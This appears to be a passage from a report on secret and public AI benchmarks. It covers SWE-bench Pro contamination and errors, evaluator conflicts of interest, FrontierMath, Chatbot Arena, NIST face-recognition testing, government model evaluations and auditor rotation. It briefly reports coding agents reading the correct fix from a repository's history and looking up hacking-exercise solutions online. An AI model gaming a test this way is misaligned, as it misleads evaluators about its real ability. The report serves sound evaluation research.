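The held-out set is meant to detect overfitting to the public set. Its tasks are private but come from public projects, so a developer's training data may include the real fixes. Deng and colleagues chose projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. They expect this to deter companies from training on the projects, but the licences can't prevent it. Only the commercial set uses code that was never on the public web.

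By mid-September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both boards that had published scores. The commercial figures below come from Morph, which sells tools for coding agents and copied the figures from Scale's board. Scale used the same agent software for all four models on both sets.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
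| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

With sets of this size, each difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so Opus 4.6's difference could be due to chance, but the other three almost certainly are not. Even those three do not show contamination, because Scale never matched the two sets for difficulty.

Morph's full table contains much larger differences, which are easy to misread. It lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on the public set and 14.9% on the commercial one, a difference of 27 points. When Scale first ran both sets, GPT-5 scored only about 23% on the public tasks, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. Scale later allowed most models on the public board more steps and unlimited spending, but GPT-5's commercial score still seems to be the original one. The original difference of about 8 points is therefore the fairer comparison.

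The held-out set would allow a better comparison, since Scale built it to mirror the public set, but Scale says it will not put the results on its public leaderboards. Even this match would be rough, because some projects are too hard for nearly every model, while on others certain models solve more than half of the tasks. If a model's success rate varies between projects with a standard deviation of 15 points, its averages for 11 projects and 12 others will differ by around 6 points by chance. Scale could correct for this by using both sets to test models that predate the public release.

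Morph reports that the software packages for the tasks included each project's full change history, which contained the correct fix, so a model could look up the answer without having seen it in training. One user found that Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 21% of 100 tasks. If Scale packaged the commercial tasks the same way, keeping them off the web would not have prevented this.

### Errors in the tests

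In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro to other developers as a replacement for an older coding test. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after an audit that it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 public tasks, and five software engineers then reviewed each one. They judged 249 tasks, or 34% of the public set, to be broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

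One broken task asks for a table of contents in an exact format. The instructions show one space at the start of a line, but the grading test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. An earlier audit of 100 tasks, published on the forum LessWrong as *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found another broken task, involving a program whose "is not one of" command wrongly did the same thing as "is one of". The programmers later fixed the command, but Scale had copied the tests from before the fix, so only an incorrect solution could pass.

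Other tests were too lenient, so broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it. They can also favor models that have memorized the original fix, because those models can supply details that the test requires but the task doesn't state.

In September 2026 Scale released a second version of the public set with 642 validated tasks. Scale reports that the reference solutions pass all of them, but this check would not catch an overly strict test, which the reference solution would normally pass too. Claude Opus 5's score of 99.4% on the new version is better evidence that the tasks are solvable. It also means the public set can hardly distinguish the best models any more.

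Outsiders found these errors because they could read the tasks. The hidden sets came from the same process. If they have the same error rate, about 340 of their 1,134 tasks are broken, and nobody outside Scale can find out which ones.

### A company that sells both training data and tests

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, argue that companies like Scale have a conflict of interest. Scale's website named OpenAI and Cohere as customers while its leaderboards ranked their models. Such a company has a reason to write tests that suit its customers, and customers might buy data in the hope of a better ranking. Bansal and Maini document the business ties but no case of a rigged test. They suggest that evaluators publicly disclose their financial interests and separate the two sides of the business, as banks do.

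Scale's closest tie, to Meta, is newer than their article. In June 2025 Meta bought about 49% of the company, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new AI lab. In October 2026 Meta's Muse models led five of the 19 boards on Scale Labs' page and took all of the top three places on three of them. Favouritism could produce this pattern, but so could training on similar data or real strength in the subjects concerned, which include law and finance. Running the Muse models on another company's legal and financial tests would help distinguish these explanations.

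Bansal and Maini's other worry applies even if everyone is honest. Scale may use the same people to write training data for its customers and to judge their models. Those people have habits, such as preferring short answers or numbered steps. A model trained on their writing picks up these habits, so they rate it higher than other judges would.

They tested this with language models in place of people:

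1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing the annotators of two rival companies, each answered 10,000 instructions.
2. Bansal and Maini trained model A on GPT-4o's answers and model B on Claude's.
3. Both models answered 805 new questions.
4. GPT-4o and Claude each chose the better answer to every question.

GPT-4o chose model A 50.7% of the time, while Claude chose it 39.1%. On the rating scale used in chess and Chatbot Arena, model A was 7 points ahead with GPT-4o as the judge and 81 points behind with Claude.

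The experiment shows that the bias can arise without cheating, but it probably exaggerates how large it is. Each imaginary company had, in effect, one annotator. A real company employs many people who disagree, so any shared taste should be weaker. The problem also largely disappears when a program checks the answers. For example, Muse Spark 1.1's lead on SWE-bench Pro can't come from annotators' taste in prose, because software tests decide whether the code works.

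Scale had already addressed some of these concerns in its launch announcement, promising to stay neutral, publish its methods and have trusted outside organisations help review its work. The outside review would matter most, because reviewers bound by a confidentiality agreement could check for favouritism and wrong answers without exposing the questions. Truong and colleagues still list this review as planned in their later account of SEAL.

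### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access

The research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, in November 2024 and kept almost all of the problems secret. The leading models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported a score of just over 25%.

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, but the public did not know this at first. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch AI to keep the funding quiet until the day it became public. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing about the link. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, but that Epoch AI should have insisted on being open with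 its contributors.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see both the problems and the solutions, apart from a holdout set. Epoch AI could still test any company's model and publish the results. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the material.

Besiroglu presented the holdout set as the safeguard that would let Epoch AI check OpenAI's results independently. But the set did not yet exist, according to statements by Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, that a forum user collected in *bruce's Shortform*. Glazer believed OpenAI's figure was accurate, but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing o3 on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. So when OpenAI announced its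 score, nobody could check it on problems that OpenAI had not seen.

Epoch AI planned a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. A set that small can expose gross cheating but not much else. A model that can solve 25% of such problems could score anywhere from about 13% to 37% on 50 of them by chance, so a modest benefit from having seen the other problems would be undetectable.

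None of this shows that OpenAI misused its access. One of its researchers said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development at all, and the problems had existed for only a few months. But a developer with the answer key can benefit without training on the problems, by privately scoring as many versions of a model as it likes and keeping the best. This is adaptive overfitting with no limit on submissions. OpenAI, which set the record on FrontierMath, had access to questions that were secret from its competitors and nearly everyone else.

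Glazer also pointed out that some problems were no harder than those in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A score of 25% could therefore come largely from the easier problems, which made it weaker evidence of ability in research-level mathematics than the benchmark's reputation suggested.

### Chatbot Arena and the choice of what to publish

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions to leak, and it uses a public formula to turn its users' votes into a rating for each model. In theory, this is a good mixture of secrecy and openness.

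*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) described an undisclosed policy that let a small group of preferred companies test many versions of a model privately, such as Meta's 27 versions of Llama 4, and publish the rating of only one. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. The formula assumes that the published ratings are an unbiased sample, which is false if a company discards its worse results.

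Singh and colleagues estimated by simulation that trying ten versions of a model raises the best rating by about 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of contests against the lower-rated model. The researchers also entered several versions of their own models in the real Arena and found that a company can gain an advantage even when the versions are identical.

The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the middle, so a gain of 100 points requires the versions' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Luck in the voting is unlikely to cause that much variation, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters like each version. If the company then releases the winning version, its customers get the model that earned the rating, though that model may be better at pleasing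 voters than at anything else. If the versions are identical, however, the whole gain is luck and should fade as new votes come in.

The Arena's operators rejected the findings and said the study contained errors. They said any developer may submit as many models as it likes, so a company that submits fewer is not treated unfairly. They also said it makes no sense to publish ratings for models that the public can't use. The first reply works only if every developer knows about the option, and Singh and colleagues say the policy was undisclosed. The second is reasonable, but the operators could publish the number of versions a company tried without publishing each version's rating. Readers could then allow for the difference between a rating that was the best of 27 and one that came from a single attempt.

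In September 2025, Scale started a leaderboard to rival LMArena. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that volunteers in more than 100 countries vote in return for free access to leading models. A wider range of voters may make the ratings more representative, but it does not stop a company from trying many versions of a model. To prevent that, Scale would need a rule about which results it publishes.

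### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues want AI testers to follow the example of the SAT. The College Board, which runs the exam, keeps the live questions secret but publishes nearly everything else, including detailed specifications of what the test covers, the reasons for them, and studies of how well scores predict university grades in different groups of students. Specialists also monitor how each question performs. Truong and colleagues rate SEAL's content as highly private and the openness of its design as low to moderate. By contrast, HELM, a Stanford benchmark, publishes its questions, the models' answers and its scoring programs, so anyone can check its results, but developers can also train on it.

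Supporters of full openness would publish everything and keep adding new questions to deal with leaks. Supporters of full secrecy think models can memorise so much that protecting the questions matters more than letting others reproduce the results.

A published design would have helped with some of the problems above. Readers would have known how many FrontierMath problems were at Olympiad level. The design could also have included the Arena's policy on private testing, but Truong and colleagues count reporting rules as part of a test's content, and they want to hide the content. Testers should publish their reporting rules, because the Arena's trouble came from one that outsiders did not know about.

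Publishing a benchmark's design helps much less with finding a wrong answer. Deng and colleagues published the design of SWE-bench Pro, describing how people rewrote the task descriptions, checked the tests for relevance and ran the reference solutions several times. This gave readers good reason to trust the benchmark, but auditors found the extra space in the table of contents only because they could compare the instructions with the test.

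SAT candidates see the questions, and one who knows the subject can complain about a bad one. A private AI test lacks this protection because the model just answers the question without reporting a problem. A tester could partly make up for this by publishing each model's result on every question, without publishing the questions themselves. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the answer key should be rechecked. But a question that every model fails may be either flawed or just hard, and only someone who reads it can tell which.

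Missing topics are easier to spot. According to the published account of SWE-bench Pro, its tasks come from programs in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, so anyone can see that it does not test C++. The writers also removed all ambiguity from the instructions, so the benchmark cannot show whether an agent would ask when a request is unclear. Scale now has a separate board for that skill. An outsider can find such an omission from the design alone if the missing thing has a name and would belong on a list of topics. A gap within a topic, like the missing reworded requests described earlier, would remain hidden.

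The SAT's studies would also be hard to copy. The College Board can compare many students' scores with their later university grades. The original SWE-bench Pro board has only 25 models, many of them closely related, and coding agents have no agreed equivalent of university grades.

### Reproducibility, ownership and expense

Some disagreements about scores on a hidden test cannot be settled. According to Morph, GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks with OpenAI's agent software and 41.0% with Scale's. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun those tasks and look for the cause of the gap. But the only figure for the hidden commercial set is Scale's, 27.7%, and a developer that thinks its model's score is too low can only ask Scale to rerun the test.

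The owner can also change or withdraw a test. The commercial board was on Scale AI's list of leaderboards in April 2026 but not on Scale Labs' page in October, when the leading models had nearly saturated the public tasks. A tester might publish single-use questions afterwards, but Scale cannot do this with the commercial tasks. The code belongs to startups, and Deng and colleagues say they cannot release it for legal reasons, so any errors in those tasks may never be found.

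New questions are expensive. MCP-Atlas required 4.6 hours of expert labour per task. At that rate, if Scale kept its admission rule on a board of 500 tasks by replacing them three times a year, the board would need 6,900 hours of labour a year, or roughly four people working full time. Scale can spread that expense across a business that already employs experts to write training data. A small nonprofit has to find a sponsor, and the companies most willing to pay for hard tests may be the ones that want to score well on them. Epoch AI approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before it reached its agreement with OpenAI.

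## Secret tests held by governments

A government can pay for a test with taxes, whereas Epoch AI needed money from a company whose models it was going to rank. A government can also use material that no company could collect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software on secret photographs since at least 2006. This is probably the longest-running hidden government test in AI.

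### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST tests face recognition software free of charge on two tasks. Verification compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as a passport gate does. Identification searches a large collection for a match. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes the test photographs as mugshots, visa pictures and images from border kiosks, none of them public. The identification searches cover up to 12 million people.

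Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, set out the procedure:

1. The vendor sends NIST finished software. NIST requires it in compiled form, which makes it hard to see how the software works.
2. NIST runs it on sample images and checks that it gives the same outputs as it did at the vendor.
3. NIST runs it on the hidden photographs. The software may not learn from them or contact any server.
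4. NIST publishes the error rates, including separate rates for different groups of people.

The photographs never leave NIST, so vendors cannot log them. If NIST catches software trying to open a network connection, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. The arrangement also protects the vendor's secrets, and it works because face recognition software is small enough to hand over to NIST.

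Vendors still learn from their scores, so NIST accepts only one submission from each vendor every four months, partly to slow tuning. In the attack on 4,000 questions described earlier, 100 submissions gained 3.6 points. A vendor would need 33 years to make that many at NIST's rate. A vendor could try to submit under several names, but NIST requires an organisational email address and a real web presence. According to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026), newcomers to the identification test must now also reach a minimum accuracy in verification.

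Published scores can reveal who is in the hidden photographs. *Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data* (Goldberg, Fanti and colleagues, 2025) explains how a dishonest vendor could find out whether a man, Bob, is in the collection that NIST searches. The vendor hides a picture of Bob in its software. Whenever NIST runs a search, the software first looks for Bob. If it finds him, it carries out the requested search properly, and if it doesn't, it answers badly, so a high published score means that Bob is in the collection.

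In a simulation with public photographs of celebrities, the attack identified 98 of 100 people in the collection without a false alarm. Goldberg and colleagues told NIST, which took steps to make the attack harder. The attack threatens privacy more than the validity of the test, since each submission reveals little. But it shows that published results can reveal information about the test data even when the data stays on a sealed computer.

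### What the hidden photographs protect against

Research on public photographs suggests how much NIST gains from secrecy. IJB-C is a widely used set of photographs of 3,531 people. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) searched for these people in WebFace42M, a large training collection whose makers had tried to remove them. The search flagged 14% of the 3,531. A manual check of 100 flagged people confirmed about 69%, which implies that roughly 10% of the people in IJB-C are in the training data.

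To measure a face recognition model's accuracy, testers first set a threshold for how alike two faces must look, so that only a tiny share of pairs of different people pass. Then they count how many pairs of the same person fail. Training teaches a model to tell apart the people in its data. If those people are also in the test, the tester can set a lower threshold, so fewer pairs of the same person fail and the measured accuracy rises.

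To measure the effect, Dai and colleagues took a model they had trained on WebFace42M and tested it on MS1MV3, a collection of photographs of about 93,000 people. Their search had flagged 89% of these people as present in WebFace42M. They then removed the flagged people from the test and measured the same model's errors again.

| False matches allowed | Increase in missed matches |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 times |
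| 1 in 100,000 | 6.3 times |
| 1 in a million | 13.9 times |

Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. The increases would probably be smaller on IJB-C, where far fewer people overlap with the training data. IJB-C is also too small to measure accuracy reliably at one false match in a million. Dai and colleagues calculate that it provides the equivalent of 2.7 million independent comparisons at that setting, enough for about three false matches, and testers usually want at least ten. Contamination also affected models differently, and correcting for it halved the lead that Dai and colleagues' own model had over a public one.

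NIST reports its visa and border results at a false match rate of one in a million, the setting at which contamination distorted results the most. Its test photographs are not on the web, so a model is much less likely to have trained on them, though some of the same people will appear in other pictures online.

None of this measures how much vendors have used years of scores to tune their software to NIST's photographs. A good check would be to run old and new software on new photographs, much as Recht and colleagues did with ImageNet. If the newer versions' advantage were smaller there, tuning probably accounted for part of their advantage on the original photographs. NIST makes this comparison harder by normally running only a vendor's two latest versions on new photographs. Still, *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* reports that search accuracy improved by a factor of 20 between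 2014 and 2018, which is probably too much for tuning alone to explain.

### Failures that NIST found and missed

In December 2019 NIST published a study of nearly 200 face recognition algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, accuracy varied between demographic groups in most of the algorithms. The hidden test clearly exposed a failure that much of the industry shared, but its secrecy contributed little to the finding. NIST found the differences because it compared demographic groups and had photographs of enough people to do so.

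*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the differences remained after the failure was exposed.

NIST's tests have been much weaker on poor images. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) point out in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* that the best algorithms score up to 99.95% on standard tests, but that these tests mostly leave out bad weather, motion blur and crowds. About 14% of NIST's images come from webcams at service desks, which are less controlled than mugshots but still much more controlled than street camera footage. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after software misidentified him from a poor surveillance image.

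The omission affects many users. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) reports that at least 3,750 state and local police agencies in the United States use face recognition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives an error rate of about one in 1,000 in controlled settings, and describes accuracy on surveillance images as much lower and harder to measure.

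Canmetin and colleagues also cite a review of police trials in London that could confirm only 8 of 42 matches. Software with high test scores can still produce mostly false alarms when few of the people it scans are wanted. Suppose 20,000 people walk past a camera, 10 of them wanted by the police, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. It will raise about 20 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones.

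Scale causes a similar problem. Some systems search hundreds of millions of faces. At a fixed threshold, a search of 300 million faces has 25 times as many chances of a false match as NIST's largest search.

Outsiders could spot these omissions because NIST publishes its test's design, though not its photographs. In a presentation, the vendor ROC (2024) asked NIST to add faces from video to its regular tests, a gap that more hidden mugshots would not have filled.

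### CAISI and DeepSeek

NIST also houses the US government's main tester of advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI saw how public tests can fail when it examined records of AI agents attempting Cybench, a set of 40 public hacking exercises. OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up a solution online in three cases, and o3 had done so in one.

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on nine tests. It kept two of them from developers as far as it could: PortBench, CAISI's own test of how well models rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language, and ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set.

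| Test | Held out | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Yes | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Yes | 63% | – | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | No | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | No | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests, average | No | 94% | 92% | 96% |

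DeepSeek's own report suggested that its model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months. DeepSeek's model was on average slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on the science, mathematics and SWE-bench tests, but 16 and 17 points behind on the two held-out tests.

The table gives two reasons to be cautious about concluding that DeepSeek had trained on the public questions. First, DeepSeek was also 14 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from exercises on a university's cybersecurity site and did not count as held out. Second, DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.4 mini was no smaller on hidden questions. It led by an average of 3 points on the science, mathematics and SWE-bench tests and by 3 points on PortBench. If leaks had inflated DeepSeek's scores alone, its lead should have been smaller on PortBench.

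The more likely reason for much of the gap with Opus is the near-saturation of several public tests. The eight-month estimate therefore depends heavily on which tests CAISI chose, whether or not secrecy mattered. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

CAISI itself ran DeepSeek's model on cloud processors, so it did not need to send PortBench to the company. It first reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check that the model was working properly, a check similar to NIST's sample images. Opus and GPT-5.4 mini are closed models, which normally run on servers their developers control, so PortBench has presumably passed through American companies' systems. If so, the test is fully private for Chinese open models but only semi-private for American closed ones, and a leak would favour the American companies.

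CAISI's account mentions no exchange with DeepSeek and no change to the model as a result. CAISI published the evaluation on 1 May, after the weights were public, so it could inform buyers but not affect the release.

### The UK institute and Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) said in 2024 that it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the results. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give another reason for secrecy that applies especially to governments. A test of hacking or other dangerous skills may contain harmful information, so a leak could cause harm beyond manipulated results.

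In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their results a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. They ran only selected tests because of the way the model was hosted, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave no details, but a natural reason would be reluctance to expose unpublished tests. By contrast, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, on a copy that it hosted itself.

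The institutes used both public and private tests. ExploitBench, a public one from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. The Last Ones, presumably one of the private tests, is a simulated company network. Breaking into it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Average steps completed in The Last Ones |
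|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| Leading US models | Significantly higher | 28.5 |

Both tests put the models in the same order, so the network test supported the public result. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Although two governments had hidden tests, the institutes based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on the public test, ExploitBench, alone. They gave that estimate a wider margin of error than usual. As with DeepSeek, the published assessment does not mention what Moonshot learned in advance or any change it made.

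### Classified tests and legal powers

Some tests are too sensitive to describe publicly. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, the US government told the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of whether AI models could speed up cyberattacks. It also told the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests of nuclear risks. A private tester would have great difficulty writing the nuclear questions, because it may not know which details matter and could not lawfully hold some of the answers.

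According to Anthropic, the NNSA tested its models and then gave the company a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from ordinary questions about nuclear energy or medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a filter, which it said was 96% accurate in early tests. The company could thus act on classified knowledge without receiving it. But outsiders can't tell from the filter's accuracy how the models did on the classified questions.

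American testers mostly depend on agreements with developers, who can decline to sign if they find the terms too demanding. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these agreements in 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can demand documents and information from developers. If these do not show whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may demand access through the developer's usual interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,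 whichever is higher.

The Act does not require the Commission to hold hidden tests of its own, and legal power to test a model does not by itself keep the test secret. If the Commission's experts sent secret questions through a developer's interface, those questions would immediately become semi-private.

### Hiding both the questions and the model

Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem. It exists when the developer and the evaluator each require some information that the other wants to keep private.

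An evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer is especially anxious to protect. The developer may want to see the test questions to check that a bad result is fair. The evaluator also wants proof that the released model is the one it tested, because a developer could submit one version and release another.

Testers can download an open-weight model, so only the questions need protecting. For closed models, the simplest solution is for testers to work at the developer's offices, as embedded assessors now do. This protects the model well, but the developer can still record the questions unless the testers also control the computer that runs the model.

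A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory while it runs, so not even the computer's owner can read it. The developer loads the model, the tester loads the questions, and the enclave releases only results that both have agreed on. The chip signs a record of the program it is running, so each side can check that the other has not changed the program. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes this approach and came from a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software.

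OpenMined announced in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that its software had made such a test possible. But the method is not yet routine, and in 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined to research it further.

Model size is one obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. The H200, one of the chips CAISI used to test DeepSeek, holds 141 gigabytes, so storing the model takes at least eight of them, and running it takes additional memory. The enclave has to protect all of the chips and the connections between them. Both sides must also trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken into earlier kinds of enclave.

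Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read, and secure multi-party computation divides a calculation so that no participant sees all of the inputs. Both are far too slow for a large model. If encryption made a model 10,000 times slower, a ten-second answer would take about 28 hours. A test like The Last Ones would be infeasible, because an agent attempting it may use up to 100 million tokens.

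A simpler cryptographic method, already practical, is to compare short digital fingerprints of the weights, which can show that the tested and released models are identical without revealing the weights of either. Someone trustworthy still has to calculate the fingerprint from the weights that are actually running, and an enclave could do this too.

Enclaves suit a fixed list of questions better than open-ended work, because both sides must decide in advance what information may leave the enclave. They also leave safety testers with a problem. If a model fails, a score alone gives its developer little help in fixing it, but any question the tester reveals is no longer secret. A tester could write two matched sets of questions, show the developer the failures from one and use the other for the retest. That would double the expense of writing questions, but it would also show whether the developer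 had fixed the general problem or just the examples it saw.

### Should governments hold the tests?

Governments avoid the conflicts of interest that affected Scale and FrontierMath. Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST's face tests as high, mainly because NIST is neutral and has nothing to sell. Its record supports that view, since it published the demographic study even though the results embarrassed much of the industry.

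Frontier AI is a harder case because governments have a stake in the outcome. CAISI's evaluations measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, and the American government wants American models to lead. DeepSeek cannot check its PortBench score. Its ARC-AGI-2 result is easier to verify because the ARC Prize Foundation holds those questions and could repeat the test. DeepSeek trailed Opus 4.6 by nearly the same amount on both tests, which is some reassurance about the PortBench score, though the tests measure different skills.

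Politicians can also redirect a government tester quickly. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, and by late 2026 NIST was calling it CAISSI, in line with the government's new term "super intelligence". A minister who can re-establish the institute can presumably also change what it looks for, and outsiders would struggle to notice if the tests were secret. The new names are only weak evidence of a change in the tests, since NIST kept all its procedures for vendors when it renamed its face recognition programme.

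Secret government tests can contain mistakes, like any other tests. OpenAI's reviewers could read SWE-bench Pro's public tasks and found that roughly 30% were broken. Nobody outside the government can check PortBench in the same way. CAISI plans to publish a detailed description of PortBench, which will help outsiders judge what it covers but not whether its answers are correct. A second agency with the right security clearance could review the questions without making them public.

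The most serious objection is that a secret test could create shared blind spots. NIST tested hundreds of algorithms on much the same kinds of photographs, so its neglect of poor images affected them all. A secret test that every AI developer had to pass could do the same on a larger scale, because developers would have a strong reason to fix the problems they expected it to cover and less reason to look for others. This is particularly likely if sales depend on the test, and CAISI already has an agreement to support evaluations when the federal government buys AI.

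Keeping national tests separate would reduce this risk. Suppose each of two institutes has a 30% chance of missing a failure. Both will miss it 30% of the time if they use the same test, but only 9% of the time if they choose their tests independently. Real institutes read the same research and worry about the same threats, so the true figure would lie in between. Joint exercises like the one on Kimi K3 save work, but the institutes gain more protection when each also runs tests the other has not seen.

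## What financial auditing learned from rotating auditors

Rotating evaluators provides two opinions one after the other, rather than at the same time as two institutes with separate tests would. Financial auditing has used rotation for about fifty years. Auditing differs from AI testing in important ways, but probably no other field has studied replacing evaluators as thoroughly.

An auditor checks a company's accounts and states whether they give a fair picture of its finances. Investors and lenders need this check because the managers who prepare the accounts have reasons to make them look good. But the company pays its own auditor, which weakens the check. A team from an audit firm does the work under a lead partner, who is responsible for the opinion, and a second partner reviews the work. Partner rotation replaces the lead partner with another from the same firm after a set number of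 years, while firm rotation requires the company to hire a different firm.

### Arguments for and against

*Auditor tenure and rotation* (Lennox, 2014) explains the financial argument for rotating audit firms with an example. Suppose an audit firm earns a profit of $10 a year from a client and expects to keep it for ten years. If the firm angers the client's managers and they dismiss it, it loses $100. If the law forces the firm to leave after five years, it loses at most $50, so it has less reason to approve doubtful accounts. Rotating partners within the firm reduces this pressure much less, because the firm keeps the client.

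Another argument for rotation is that auditors can grow too close to their clients. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections* (Winn, 2014) reports that Andersen's staff had permanent offices at Enron's headquarters and went on ski trips with Enron employees. A new auditor has no such friendships and did not approve last year's accounts, so it may question things its predecessor had stopped noticing. The predecessor may also take more care in its final year, knowing that another auditor will soon review its work.

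Opponents reply that a new auditor knows less about the business and is more likely to miss errors in its first years. It also has less reason to learn the business, because it can use that knowledge for only a few years. Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made both points in testimony about a five-year limit. He said that if an auditor knows too little in the first two years to find the problems, and doesn't care in the last two because the client is leaving, "you have knocked off four-fifths of the period".

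Firm rotation has other drawbacks. The company has to invite bids, choose a firm and explain its business to a new team. Audit firms may bid low to win the work and then do less testing. Rotation might help small audit firms by putting more contracts up for bidding, but it might also hurt them. A multinational that has to leave one of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, will probably hire another.

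Both sides can be right about rotation even if it barely changes audit quality, because a new auditor may be more independent but less well informed. The usual definition of audit quality, from a 1981 paper by Linda DeAngelo, is the probability that an auditor both discovers a serious error and reports it. Suppose a long-standing auditor discovers 80% of errors and reports 80% of those, or 64% of the total. If a newcomer discovers only 70% but reports 90% of those, the total is 63%, and investors are about as well off as before.

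### Rules and reversals

Countries have reached very different conclusions, and several have changed their minds.

| Date | Place | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Italy | Firm rotation after nine years |
| 1978 | United States | Partner rotation after seven years |
| 1988 | Spain | Firm rotation after nine years, repealed in 1995 |
| 2002 | United States | Partner limit cut to five years |
| 2006 | Italy | Partner rotation after six years, in addition to firm rotation |
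| 2006 | South Korea | Firm rotation, abandoned by 2010 |
| 2016 | European Union | Firm rotation after ten years, partner rotation after seven |

The American accounting profession adopted partner rotation as a cheaper alternative to firm rotation, which a Senate report had raised in 1977. After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act cut the time that lead and reviewing partners could stay on a client's audit to five years and set up a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It also ordered a study of firm rotation by the General Accounting Office, which investigates spending and policy for Congress.

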